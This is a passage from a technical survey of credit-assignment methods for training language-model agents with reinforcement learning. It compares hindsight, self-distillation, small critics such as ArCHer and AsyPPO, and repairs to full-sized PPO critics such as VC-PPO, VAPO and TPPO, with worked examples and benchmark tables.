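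The formula has the same form as GraphHCA's raw credit, but the probability of the known answer measures only how well the policy could answer now, while a value also includes what the policy is likely to find out later. If the good search returns a link to the right page but no text from it, the policy may be no closer to stating the answer. The search then gets almost no credit, and opening the page gets nearly all of it.

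Adding these gains to the reward can also change the goal of training. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 at the start, 0.4 after the search and 0.1 after opening the wrong page. The gains are +2.08 and −1.39, so the agent receives a total of +0.69 for an attempt that fails. The intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based rewards, but the final potential is not zero, so the guarantee does not hold. Across nearly 4,000 attempts, *CIGPO* (2026) reports an average accumulated information gain of 4.06 for correct attempts and 2.10 for wrong ones. The paper warns that higher gains may reflect easier questions instead of better use of evidence.

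The method also needs a reference answer that the policy can score. It suits factual questions with short answers better than programming, where many programs can be correct and the policy may assign the reference solution a low probability even when it is about to write a different correct one.

### Learning from feedback by self-distillation

Self-distillation can give credit to every token, including those in failed attempts. The policy first makes an attempt. The same policy then receives feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution, and computes new probabilities for the tokens it wrote. With the feedback in its prompt it acts as the teacher, and without it as the student. The credit for a token yₜ is

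log π(yₜ | sₜ, feedback) − log π(yₜ | sₜ)

If an error message shows that the agent used the wrong file name, the teacher should give the tokens of that name a much lower probability and leave most of the others unchanged. Training the student to match the teacher on text the student wrote is equivalent to a policy gradient that uses the difference between their log-probabilities as the credit, as long as the teacher's probabilities are held fixed. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) applies this method to search agents. It computes the loss only on tokens the student generated, because the search results come from the environment.

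Self-distillation is closely related to hindsight credit. If the only feedback is that the attempt succeeded, and the teacher's probabilities are accurate, the credit is log(h/π). A student that matched this teacher would take the action from the first example with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, which would raise the student's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.47. Self-distillation compares one model's probabilities under two prompts, unlike a process reward based on the likelihood ratio of two models.

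### What stands in for the auxiliary model

These methods avoid training a second model and holding it in memory, but most of them have other requirements. HCAPO and self-distillation need an extra pass of the policy over each attempt. This pass is fairly quick, because a model can score existing text in parallel but must generate new text one token at a time. Tan and colleagues found that it took 8.3% of training time. Information gain usually needs a known answer, and GraphHCA needs recurring states.

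HCAPO, information gain and self-distillation also depend on the policy's probabilities being accurate in a way that ordinary training does not check. Training on real outcomes corrects a critic's wrong predictions, but outcome rewards do not directly correct the policy's estimate of how probable an action was given that the attempt succeeded. A policy that misinterprets a task may do so again when it reads the outcome, so it is likely to make the same mistakes as an evaluator that it made as an agent.

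A stronger policy should be a better evaluator, so this kind of credit could improve without enlarging a separate model. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of hindsight, but their results are mixed. HCAPO's lead over GRPO was 14.2 points on ALFWorld with the smaller policy and 13.8 with the larger one, and on WebShop it fell from 11.7 to 7.7. Averaging each step's credit with the next step's raised the larger policy's success rate on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9% but barely helped the smaller one. These results cover only two policy sizes, and success rates on ALFWorld, the easier benchmark, are already high, so they cannot show whether a policy's judgement of its own steps improves as fast as its ability to act.

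## Small auxiliary networks and small critics

A separate evaluator can learn from real outcomes, but one as large as the policy takes a lot of compute, so developers want to know how small it can be and still guide a large policy.

A small evaluator can be either a small head or a small reader. A small head is a layer or two that converts a large model's internal activations into a number. It adds few parameters, but the large model must still process the text. A small reader is a complete language model, much smaller than the policy, that processes the text itself. It uses little memory but may not be capable enough to interpret a stronger policy's output.

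### Crediting each step with a change in prediction

Many small evaluators use an idea that Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, developed for tasks with delayed rewards. They trained an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps an internal memory. At every step it predicts the attempt's final total reward. If gₜ is the prediction after step t, the step's credit is

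cₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

where the value before the first step is set at 0. A correction at the end, R − g_T, covers whatever the last prediction g_T got wrong. The credits and the correction therefore add up to exactly R. For the failed search, with a network that is slightly too optimistic about the wrong answer, they would be:

| Turn | Prediction after the turn | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Searches well | 0.6 | +0.6 |
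| Picks the wrong page | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| Answers wrongly | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Correction | (actual outcome: 0) | −0.05 |

The search's +0.6 includes the 0.4 chance of success the agent had before searching. Every other first query would get the same 0.4, so the 0.4 does not affect which query training favours.

RUDDER keeps each attempt's total reward unchanged, so the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are wrong, as with potential-based rewards. But it speeds up learning most when the algorithm can credit a step with its own share of the reward and ignore all later shares. This credit is correct on average only if the predictions are accurate.

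A difference between two predictions can be more accurate than either of them. If each prediction has an error with standard deviation σ, and the two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the credit has standard deviation

σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

If the error in each prediction has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, the error in the difference between two consecutive predictions has a standard deviation of 0.14 when the errors are independent and 0.03 when their correlation is 0.95. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM partly for this reason. Its consecutive predictions rely on the same stored information, so their errors tend to cancel when one is subtracted from the other. A network that evaluates each state separately makes less correlated errors, which can give credit to steps where nothing relevant happened.

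RUDDER finished with a higher average score than ordinary PPO in 29 of 52 Atari games and a lower one in the other 23. It helped most in games with long delays between an action and its reward, such as Bowling. According to the paper, LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and for Atari, RUDDER's LSTM was trained on chunks of 500 frames.

### Small heads on large models

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a more direct successor to RUDDER. It trains a network to give each step a contribution cₜ, and minimises the squared difference between the sum of the contributions and the outcome:

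(Σₜ cₜ − R)²

*SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language-model agents. It trains a progress estimator to predict each turn's contribution, so that the contributions over an attempt add up to the task's completion. A turn's credit is its contribution, which equals the change in accumulated progress. Zhang describes the estimator as a small multilayer perceptron (a simple network of a few layers) that adds almost no compute. Such a network takes vectors as input, so another model has to convert the text first.

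Matching the sum does not guarantee that the right steps get the credit. In a failed attempt, contributions of 0, 0 and 0 fit the outcome as well as +0.6, −0.45 and −0.15. The estimator can learn which is right only by comparing many attempts that share some steps but not others. It could also assign the whole outcome to the last turn, where the text may show whether the task succeeded, and still fit every attempt. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". They reduce it by giving the network the differences between consecutive states, so that a late state cannot reveal everything that came before.

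SPA-RL also rewards grounding, which means choosing actions that the environment can execute. This extra reward can change which policy is best, even if the contributions add up exactly. On WebShop, ALFWorld and VirtualHome (a simulation of household activities), Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5% in success rate over the best earlier method. The evaluation scripts in their code repository, *SPA RL Agent* (2025), are for a 3-billion-parameter policy.

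Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, train no new evaluator at all. They start from a reward model of the usual kind for human preferences, a language model with an output layer that scores a finished answer. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, and its loss is

−log σ( S(x, preferred answer) − S(x, rejected answer) )

where S is the score, x the prompt and σ the logistic function. RED applies the same output layer after every token and credits each token with the change in score:

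cₜ = S(x, y₁…yₜ) − S(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

These credits add up to S(x, y) − S(x), the score of the full answer minus the score of the prompt alone. The policy cannot change the prompt's score, so the best policy under the reward model stays the same. Computing the credits takes very little extra compute, because the reward model already computes activations for every token when it scores the answer. But the reward model was trained to score only finished answers, so its scores for unfinished ones may not predict the final score well.

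Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers to general questions with those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Policy | PPO: wins / losses | PPO with RED: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% |
| LLaMA 3, 8 billion | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% |

RED helped the oldest model a great deal. With the two newer models, wins and losses rose about equally, so the gap between them hardly changed. Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token credits, as large as the credits' own variation, while keeping each answer's total credit fixed, and RED still beat ordinary PPO. They interpret this as robustness, but it also suggests that the benefit did not depend much on crediting the right tokens. They add that RED cannot accurately reward individual reasoning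 steps, which makes gains in mathematics and coding difficult without specialised data.

A small head saves the most when training already runs the large model for another purpose. Training with rule-based rewards has no reward model, so the head would need activations from the policy or from another large model. The policy's activations change as it trains, so the head must keep adapting. Another large model can stay frozen, but it takes up memory, which cancels much of the saving.

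### A small reader that judges whole turns

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic that takes the conversation itself as input and evaluates whole turns. The critic consists of RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, and small heads that estimate the action value Q and the state value V. The policy in most experiments was GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters, so the critic was small only in absolute terms.

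The two estimates train each other:

Q loss: ( Q(s, a) − r − γ·V(s′) )²

V loss: ( V(s) − Q(s, a′) )²

In the first line, a is a turn from a past attempt, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the state that followed. In the second line, a′ is a new turn that the current policy writes for the same state. The targets come from slowly updated copies of the networks, which keeps the targets from shifting too quickly.

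This lets the critic learn from attempts by older versions of the policy (off-policy training). Those records stay valid because the environment's response to a turn does not depend on which policy wrote it. The new turns in the second loss reflect the current policy's behaviour. The policy then trains on turns it has just written, with Q − V as the reward at the end of each turn, without further interaction with the environment.

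Judging turns instead of tokens also shortens the chain of predictions. A game of twenty questions has at most 20 turns but may have hundreds of tokens, and each prediction can pass on an error. Zhou and colleagues prove that the worst-case error bound is larger for a token-level critic than for a turn-level one by a factor of γ√L, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the factor is 7.6.

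In a twenty-questions word-guessing game, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that took PPO more than 100,000. Much of this gain may come from reusing old attempts, which PPO discards, rather than from better credit assignment. In another guessing game, ArCHer's training became unstable when it kept only the latest 48 attempts.

Mistral 7B, which is about 56 times as large as RoBERTa-base, was also tested as the policy and learned much faster than GPT-2. This is an early sign that a very small model can guide a much larger policy, but the task was easy, with only ten possible words and a conversation made up of short questions with yes-or-no answers. A critic's job is much harder when the policy writes thousands of tokens of mathematics.

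### The size threshold in AsyPPO

Liu and colleagues used AsyPPO (Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization) to test small critics on mathematical reasoning. The policies had 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the critics were smaller models from the same Qwen3 family.

| Critic | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One, 0.6 billion | 8 billion | Policy improved, but less than with a critic of its own size |
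| One, 1.7 billion | 8 billion | Policy learned |
| One, 1.7 billion | 14 billion | Critic failed to guide the policy reliably |
| One, 4 billion | 14 billion | Policy learned |
| Two, 1.7 billion each | 14 billion | Policy learned |
| Two, 4 billion each | 14 billion | Best results |

Liu and colleagues suggest that small critics make inaccurate predictions partly because they are unfamiliar with the unusual lines of reasoning that larger models tend to produce. The results do not fit a fixed ratio of critic size to policy size, under which a 750-billion-parameter policy such as GLM-5.2 might need a critic of around 100 billion parameters. The 0.6-billion-parameter critic had 7.5% as many parameters as the policy it helped, while the critic that failed had 12% as many as its 14-billion-parameter policy. The larger policy also trained on a different set of hard problems, which may have added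 to the demands on its critic.

Adding a second critic helps only if the two make different errors. If each has an error variance of σ² and the errors have correlation ρ, the average of their predictions has an error variance of

σ² · (1 + ρ)/2

Averaging two critics halves the variance of their error if their errors are independent, but has no benefit if the errors are identical. In classical reinforcement learning, critics disagree because they start from different random parameters. Language-model critics start from the same pretrained model, with only their output layers initialized differently. When Liu and colleagues trained two of them on the same data, their predictions were nearly identical and using both barely improved the policy.

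Liu and colleagues therefore trained each critic on different responses to the same problems. The policy generated 32 responses to each problem, and each of the two critics learned from a different half of them and their outcomes. A random split of the whole dataset could have given one critic most of the responses to some problems, and they warn that the resulting disagreements can destabilise training. With the split by response, the critics' predictions differed clearly and the 8-billion-parameter policy learned better. Using more than two critics brought no comparable gain. Averaging the critics' predictions cannot remove errors that both share, such as errors on arguments that are too hard for models of their size.

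AsyPPO also uses the critics' disagreement to decide where to update the policy. It skips the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most, on the assumption that little is left to learn there. It also excludes the 20% of tokens where they disagree most from the entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Many of these tokens are adverbs and interjections that do not affect the solution. In one test that used every response four times, skipping the tokens with the most agreement raised accuracy by about 6 points.

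These changes make the result with the largest policy harder to interpret, because the runs with two critics used both rules while the runs with one critic used the ordinary PPO objective. The second 1.7-billion-parameter critic may therefore not explain all of the recovery. The two critics together also had 3.4 billion parameters, close to the size of the single critic that worked.

AsyPPO improved accuracy over PPO with a critic as large as the policy, by more than 6% for the 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% for the two larger ones. With the largest policy and two 4-billion-parameter critics, it also scored about 3 points higher than GRPO on average across four mathematics benchmarks. It used 20% less peak memory than PPO and took about 20 seconds less per training step, which brought its memory use and step time close to GRPO's.

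For the two smaller policies, Liu and colleagues set λ to 1, so the critics supplied only a baseline. These runs show that a small critic can predict outcomes well enough to reduce noise, but not that it can distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution. All the models came from one family, responses had at most 8,192 tokens, and Liu and colleagues call for more random seeds.

### Replacing retraining with a record of results

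A critic normally needs constant retraining to keep track of what the policy can do. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the critic a record of 256 problems that the policy has recently tried, with the results. A frozen 0.6-billion-parameter model turns each problem into a vector, and a small trained adapter compresses it. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables of examples, then estimates the chance that the policy will solve a new problem. When the policy changes, the developer updates the record, not the critic's parameters.

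The team measured how often V0 gave a higher score to a problem the policy would usually solve than to one it would usually fail. Random guessing would get 50%. On problems absent from the training data, V0 got 69% to 71% with three different policies, while value models as large as the policies got 51% to 56%. In an easier test where problems could recur, V0 got 88% to 91%, and a 72-billion-parameter reward model given only the problem got 54% to 69%. The comparison was uneven because the reward model was trained to score answers, but it also had no information about which policy would attempt the problem. For this kind of prediction, a record of the policy's results can matter more than the evaluator's size.

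However, V0 predicts success only at the prompt, so it cannot credit individual steps. As a baseline, even a perfect V0 would give all three turns of the failed search the same credit, as group comparison does. V0 can reduce the number of attempts needed to estimate the baseline, and *V0.5* (2026) uses it as a starting estimate for this purpose. Using V0 to direct more attempts to problems that the policy solves only sometimes also raised scores on a set of olympiad problems by about 2%. Zhang, Yao and colleagues leave values at individual tokens to future work.

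*T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to assign credit to individual turns within an attempt. It also uses a frozen 0.6-billion-parameter model and TabPFN, but its record contains 256 intermediate states from successful attempts, each with the number of turns that remained. TabPFN uses this record to estimate how many turns the agent still needs, and a turn's credit depends on how much it reduces that estimate. The method adds this credit, with a small weight, to GRPO's credit for the whole attempt.

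| Task and policy size | GRPO | GiGPO | T2SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 86.7% | 74.7% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% | 83.6% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 65.0% | 73.7% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 72.8% | 75.8% |

The GRPO and GiGPO figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gaps. With the smaller policy on ALFWorld, T2SPO's lead over GRPO is well within the spread between T2SPO's own runs (a standard deviation of 10 points). Its estimates of the turns left are also rough. On successful WebShop attempts they were off by 0.82 turns on average, while the true number of turns left falls by only one per turn. The error fell to 0.65 with 512 states in the record.

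A record of only successful attempts also doesn't show how likely failure is. In the search example, the agent is far more likely to succeed from the right page than from the wrong one, but successful attempts need one more turn from either page, so both choices get the same credit. Failed attempts can be added to the record and labelled with the maximum number of turns. This raised the larger policy's success rate on ALFWorld to 89.3%, but lowered the average success rate of both policies on WebShop.

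Although the evaluator is small, using it to estimate the remaining turns took 21% of the time of each training step on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. That share should shrink with a larger policy, because generating attempts and updating the policy would take longer while the evaluator stays the same size.

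## Why full-sized critics fail on long reasoning

After DeepSeek-R1, most open-source developers stopped using critics as large as the policy, and Wei and colleagues list unreliable value estimates among the reasons. Such critics usually start from the same pretrained model as the policy, so they should be able to follow anything it writes. Later work traced many of their failures to how developers trained them.

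### What PPO trains

PPO with a full-sized critic trains two language models side by side. GAE turns the critic's predictions and the real outcome into a credit for each token, and the critic learns by minimising the average over all tokens of

(V(sₜ) − Gₜ)², with Gₜ = Âₜ + V_old(sₜ)

Here V_old is the critic's prediction before the update, Âₜ is the GAE credit, and Gₜ is the target. If λ = 1, the credit is R − V_old(sₜ), so the target is the outcome R. An attempt of 5,000 tokens then gives the critic 5,000 training examples with the same label. If λ is below 1, the target for most tokens consists largely of the critic's own predictions for later tokens.

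Hou and colleagues and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) both note that the critic roughly doubles the memory that training needs. It also adds computation, because it must process every attempt once to make its predictions and again to learn from the outcome.

### Why answers became shorter

When developers first applied PPO to long reasoning, they started the critic as a copy of a reward model and set λ to 0.95, as they had when training chatbots on human preferences. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that with these settings the policy's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the shortening had to come from how PPO assigned credit.

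A reward model learns to score finished answers, and it tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. A critic copied from it therefore predicts values that rise along every answer, good or bad. Suppose the predictions rise steadily by 0.5 over 1,000 tokens, so each token seems to add 0.0005. With λ = 0.95, GAE adds up the equivalent of 20 such changes, and a token gets +0.01 of credit whatever it contains. Yuan and colleagues found that this bias was largest at the earliest tokens. Training therefore favoured text from the beginning of an answer, and they identify this as the cause of the shortening.

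The low λ kept the critic from correcting its errors. At λ = 0.95, the outcome's weight in a token's credit is about 0.006 for a token 100 tokens before the end, and about 5 × 10⁻²³ for one 1,000 tokens before the end. The critic's targets use the same weights, so far from the end, a token's target is almost entirely an average of the critic's predictions for later tokens, on average 20 tokens ahead. The critic therefore learns mostly from its own predictions, and its initial bias can persist.

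Yuan and colleagues made two repairs and called the result VC-PPO (Value-Calibrated PPO). They pretrained the critic on real outcomes while holding the policy fixed. During the main training they used separate values of λ, with λ = 1 for the critic's targets and usually a lower value for the policy's credits. These are the results on AIME problems with a 32-billion-parameter policy and a limit of 8,000 tokens:

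| Method | Critic's λ | Policy's λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | none | none | 35.8% |

When the critic supplied only a baseline (a policy λ of 1), the policy did worse than one trained with GRPO, but it did better when the credits also relied moderately on the critic's later predictions. This suggests that a properly trained critic can do more than reduce noise.

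Errors in the critic's predictions still bias the policy's update whenever the policy's λ is below 1, although the paper also argues that training the critic with a different λ adds no bias. The paper's derivation removes only the prediction that serves as the baseline, and the predictions for later tokens stay in the formula.

### What VAPO added

A later ByteDance paper kept both repairs and added five more changes. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 from 5% with ordinary PPO to 60%. They then removed each change in turn:

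| Change removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Pretraining the critic | 11% |
| Separate λ for critic and policy | 33% |
| Policy λ that depends on the answer's length | 45% |
| Higher upper limit for clipping | 46% |
| Equal weight for every token | 53% |
| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54% |
| Sixteen attempts per prompt instead of one | 55% |

The critic's training mattered most, since leaving out its pretraining brought back the original collapse.

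The length-dependent λ follows the rule

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where l is the number of tokens in the answer and α is a constant. The credits then look ahead over about αl tokens, a fixed fraction of the answer. VAPO used α = 0.05, so the fraction was 5%. For long answers, the outcome's weight at the first token approaches e^(−1/α), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in this case. The credits for early tokens therefore came almost entirely from the critic's predictions, and training still succeeded.

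The critic's contribution to the final score is less clear. DAPO has no critic but also uses the higher clipping limit, the equal token weights and the groups of attempts, and it scored 50% in the same comparison. VAPO scored 54% without the imitation of correct answers, so the critic may account for only about four points of its lead.

VAPO was stable across three repeated runs, which all peaked at 60% or 61%, but plain VAPO collapsed quickly when Hou and colleagues tried it in asynchronous training. They found that the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mainly because of the critic's attention layers, so SAO freezes those layers. SAO also updates the critic twice for every policy update so that the critic can keep up. With agents, it computes credit directly from the last token of one turn to the first token the policy writes in the next, skipping the environment's text,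 which the policy did not produce.

### More ways for a critic to fail

Some failures come from details that look harmless, such as the range of values a critic can output. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should bring its accuracy close to 100%. An ordinary critic can output any number, and this one predicted values below 0 and above 1. Training became stable once the output layer could produce only values between 0 and 1.

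The test also showed that a common way to judge a critic, by how much of the variation in its targets it explains, can be misleading. With λ = 0.99 for the targets, this figure quickly approached 100% because the critic was matching targets built from its own predictions, but training remained unstable. The figure was lower but meaningful when measured against real outcomes.

Attempts that reach the length limit cause a different problem. Many developers leave them out of the policy's update because the score of an unfinished solution is mostly noise. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the critic's training leaves them out too. The critic then learns the success rate among finished attempts, and the policy's update raises that rate instead of the overall one. For example, if a policy finishes 50 of 100 attempts and gets 40 right, then later finishes only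 20 and gets 18 right, its success rate among finished attempts rises from 80% to 90% while its overall success rate falls from 40% to 18%. In one of the paper's runs, with a 9-billion-parameter policy on programming problems, almost every attempt eventually hit the limit.

Zhou and colleagues therefore train the critic on all attempts and exclude unfinished ones only from the policy's update. They also give less weight to prompts whose scores vary widely, which would otherwise dominate the critic's updates. These changes, together with smaller batches for the critic, kept training stable on programming, mathematics and search tasks. The best scores were 2% to 15% higher than PPO's in relative terms, with one run per method on each task.

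*Best Practice Critic Optimization* concludes that the critic is not an inherent weakness. With the paper's repairs, PPO with one attempt per prompt beat group comparison on one 30-billion-parameter model and matched it on another. Both methods used the same total number of attempts, but the comparison did not count the critic's extra memory and computation.

### Predictions that stay flat

A stable critic may still be unable to tell good steps from bad ones. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a critic for a 4-billion-parameter policy at 19 points in each of 64 responses. They compared its predictions with the chance of success estimated from 128 to 256 continuations per point. The estimated chance often changed sharply within a response, while the critic's predictions hardly moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. Li and colleagues call this value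 flattening. It fits the earlier VinePPO finding that a critic could explain most of the variance in values and still be poor at ranking possible next lines.

During training, the critic's average prediction became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but a smaller share of the variation in its predictions was within responses.

Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The value of a square is the chance of reaching the goal from it. When they enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. The agent probably also had less experience of each square in a larger maze, so the test can't show whether the critic got worse because there were more squares or because it had too little data on each.

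One of their two explanations starts from the critic's loss. With λ = 1, every token in a response has the same target R, and the average squared error splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

Here T is the number of tokens, vₜ is the prediction at token t, and v̄ is the average prediction over the response. The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any change in the predictions adds to the loss. In the failed search, the true values before the three turns were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.15, and the outcome was 0. Treating each turn as one token gives

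0.181 = 0.147 + 0.034

On this attempt, a critic that predicted the average, 0.383, at every turn would have a lower loss (0.147) than one that made the correct predictions.

### Is a flat critic really what the loss favours?

With unlimited data, the squared error at a state is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome from that state, which is its true value. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof.

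The search example shows how correct predictions make up for the variance term. Among attempts that reach the good search results, the best flat critic predicts 0.6 both before and after the agent picks a page, and its average loss is 0.24. The correct critic predicts 0.6 before the pick and either 0.9 or 0.15 after it. Its variance term averages 0.034, but its other term falls to 0.139 because its average prediction is closer to the actual outcome. Its total loss is 0.173, well below the flat critic's.

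The claim about flattening therefore concerns finite training. Two long responses rarely share more than their opening words, so the critic trains on most states only once, with a single outcome. It could bring its loss close to zero with completely flat predictions, giving 1 throughout every successful response and 0 throughout every failed one. To learn that success became less likely at a particular line, the critic has to generalise from similar lines in other responses. If training moves the critic towards flat predictions, we would expect it to separate successful responses from failed ones more and more clearly, with less variation within each response.

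The other explanation is that the critic's inputs at neighbouring tokens contain almost the same text. Li and colleagues found that these inputs produce similar gradients, so training at every token repeats nearly the same update many times and pulls neighbouring predictions together.

### Training the critic at three points

Their fix, SP³O (Sparse Proximal Policy Optimization), applies the critic's loss at only three points in a response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get another point at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy's update is unchanged. The squared error of the predictions, after subtracting each response's average, fell by 36% at the first point, 11% at the second and 21% at the third. The critic was trained at these same points, so the figures may overstate the method's benefit.

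Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks and six tests of other kinds of reasoning also rose:

| Test and policy size | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Other reasoning, 4 billion | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| Other reasoning, 8 billion | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

The gain over PPO was much smaller with the larger policy. These runs used λ = 1, so the critic served only as a baseline, and a flat baseline does not bias the average update. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that errors within a response still matter in a finite batch. The higher scores are therefore evidence that a better critic makes updates less noisy, but not that it assigned credit to individual steps.

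Other results cast doubt on the explanation for the gain. With three randomly placed points, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, even though random points in a long response are usually far apart and should also avoid most of the repeated updates. Using fewer points also does not weaken the variance penalty among them, because the same decomposition applies to three predictions as to thousands. Covering the end of the response seems to matter by itself. Removing the extra point at 95% lowered the score only to 44.1%, but raised the rate of repetitive output from 1% to 18%.

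### A critic that adds up changes

Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic's prediction at least moves in the same direction as the chance of success. In one response, a line wrongly claiming that an equation has only one solution lowered the chance of success by 0.99, as estimated from continuations, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04. Across 512 responses per checkpoint from an 8-billion-parameter policy, the critic had the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. Noise in the continuation estimates would pull this figure towards 50%, but not below it, so the critic was somewhat worse than chance by the last checkpoint.

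Their alternative uses log-odds, written logit V = log(V/(1 − V)). By Bayes' rule, an action changes the log-odds of success by

logit V(sₜ₊₁) − logit V(sₜ) = log [ P(aₜ | sₜ, success) / P(aₜ | sₜ, failure) ]

Given good search results, the agent picks the wrong page in 10% of the attempts that later succeed and in 85% of those that fail. A wrong pick therefore changes the log-odds of success by ln(0.1/0.85) = −2.14, from 0.41 to −1.73, which lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.15.

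TPPO (Tracking-Value PPO) builds this addition into the critic. At each token the critic outputs a number f, and its prediction is

V(sₜ) = σ( f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₜ) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. If f is zero, the prediction stays the same. Each output affects all later predictions, so it learns from the errors in all of them. An ordinary critic reads the same text and could in principle produce the same values. The new form only changes which patterns are easy to learn, and nothing guarantees that the outputs match the true changes in log-odds.

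To isolate the effect of adding up changes, the team trained both kinds of critic against a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy with the same cross-entropy loss. The ordinary critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50.7% of the time, and the accumulating critic 52.7%. When the team counted only changes larger than one standard error, accuracy was 51.1% and 53.9%, so even the better critic was barely more reliable than chance.

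The policies improved far more. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

| Policy size | GRPO | PPO | VAPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 35.4% | 34.6% | 32.0% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 38.5% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 45.9% |

Slightly better accuracy in predicting direction is unlikely to explain gains of seven or eight points. The main runs again used λ = 1, where the level of the baseline is what matters, and TPPO's predictions were also closer to the continuation estimates at every position tested. The loss function also contributed, since switching an ordinary critic from squared error to cross-entropy improved PPO, and the accumulating critic did badly with squared error. On programming tasks with a 9-billion-parameter policy, the largest size tested, TPPO beat PPO by 7 points on average. Its largest lead was 15.5 points, on a benchmark where PPO training had made the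 policy worse.

Training set-ups can matter more than either fix. Li and colleagues' ordinary PPO run scored 48.5%, higher than TPPO's 45.9%, with the same 8-billion-parameter base model and nearly the same benchmarks. The two teams trained on different problem sets.

### Relying on the critic at fewer points

If most of a critic's predictions are unreliable, the policy's credits can be computed from fewer of them. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides each response at tokens the policy gave a low probability, since these often begin a new line of thought. GAE then uses λ < 1 only at these boundaries and λ = 1 elsewhere, so the critic's predictions inside a segment cancel.

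Gong and colleagues prove that longer segments lower the upper bound on the bias, assuming that segments have equal lengths and that the critic's maximum possible error grows exponentially with distance from the end. The bound overstates the harm because it includes error in the baseline, which does not bias the policy's update.

The method, which uses the critic to tell steps apart, averaged 41.0% on four mathematics benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter policy. VAPO's length-dependent λ averaged 38.9%, and λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, averaged 38.8%. The method also scored highest with policies of 4 and 14 billion parameters.

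## Whether a larger critic judges better

VC-PPO, SP³O and TPPO change how a critic trains or how it combines its outputs, but the critic still reads the text so far and produces a value in a single pass through the network. Shan and colleagues argue that the single pass is part of the problem, because some values take more computation than one pass can perform. If so, making such a critic larger would hardly improve its accuracy, and a method that depends on one would gain little from scale. Their method, GenAC (Generative Actor-Critic), uses a critic that writes out its reasoning before it gives a value.

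### The argument from expressiveness

A value can be hard to compute even when each action is easy to choose. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) builds decision problems around the task of finding a logic circuit's output. A simple illustration is an agent that receives a circuit and its inputs, works out one gate per step, and earns a reward of 1 if the last gate outputs "true". Each step is easy to choose and carry out. But the value at the start is the circuit's output, so a critic has to do the whole calculation at once to find it.

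Feng and Zhong prove that computing the optimal value is P-complete for a broad class of decision problems in which very shallow circuits can represent both the environment and the best policy. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P-complete problems, such as finding a circuit's output, are the hardest in P, in the sense that a simple program can translate any other problem in P into any of them.

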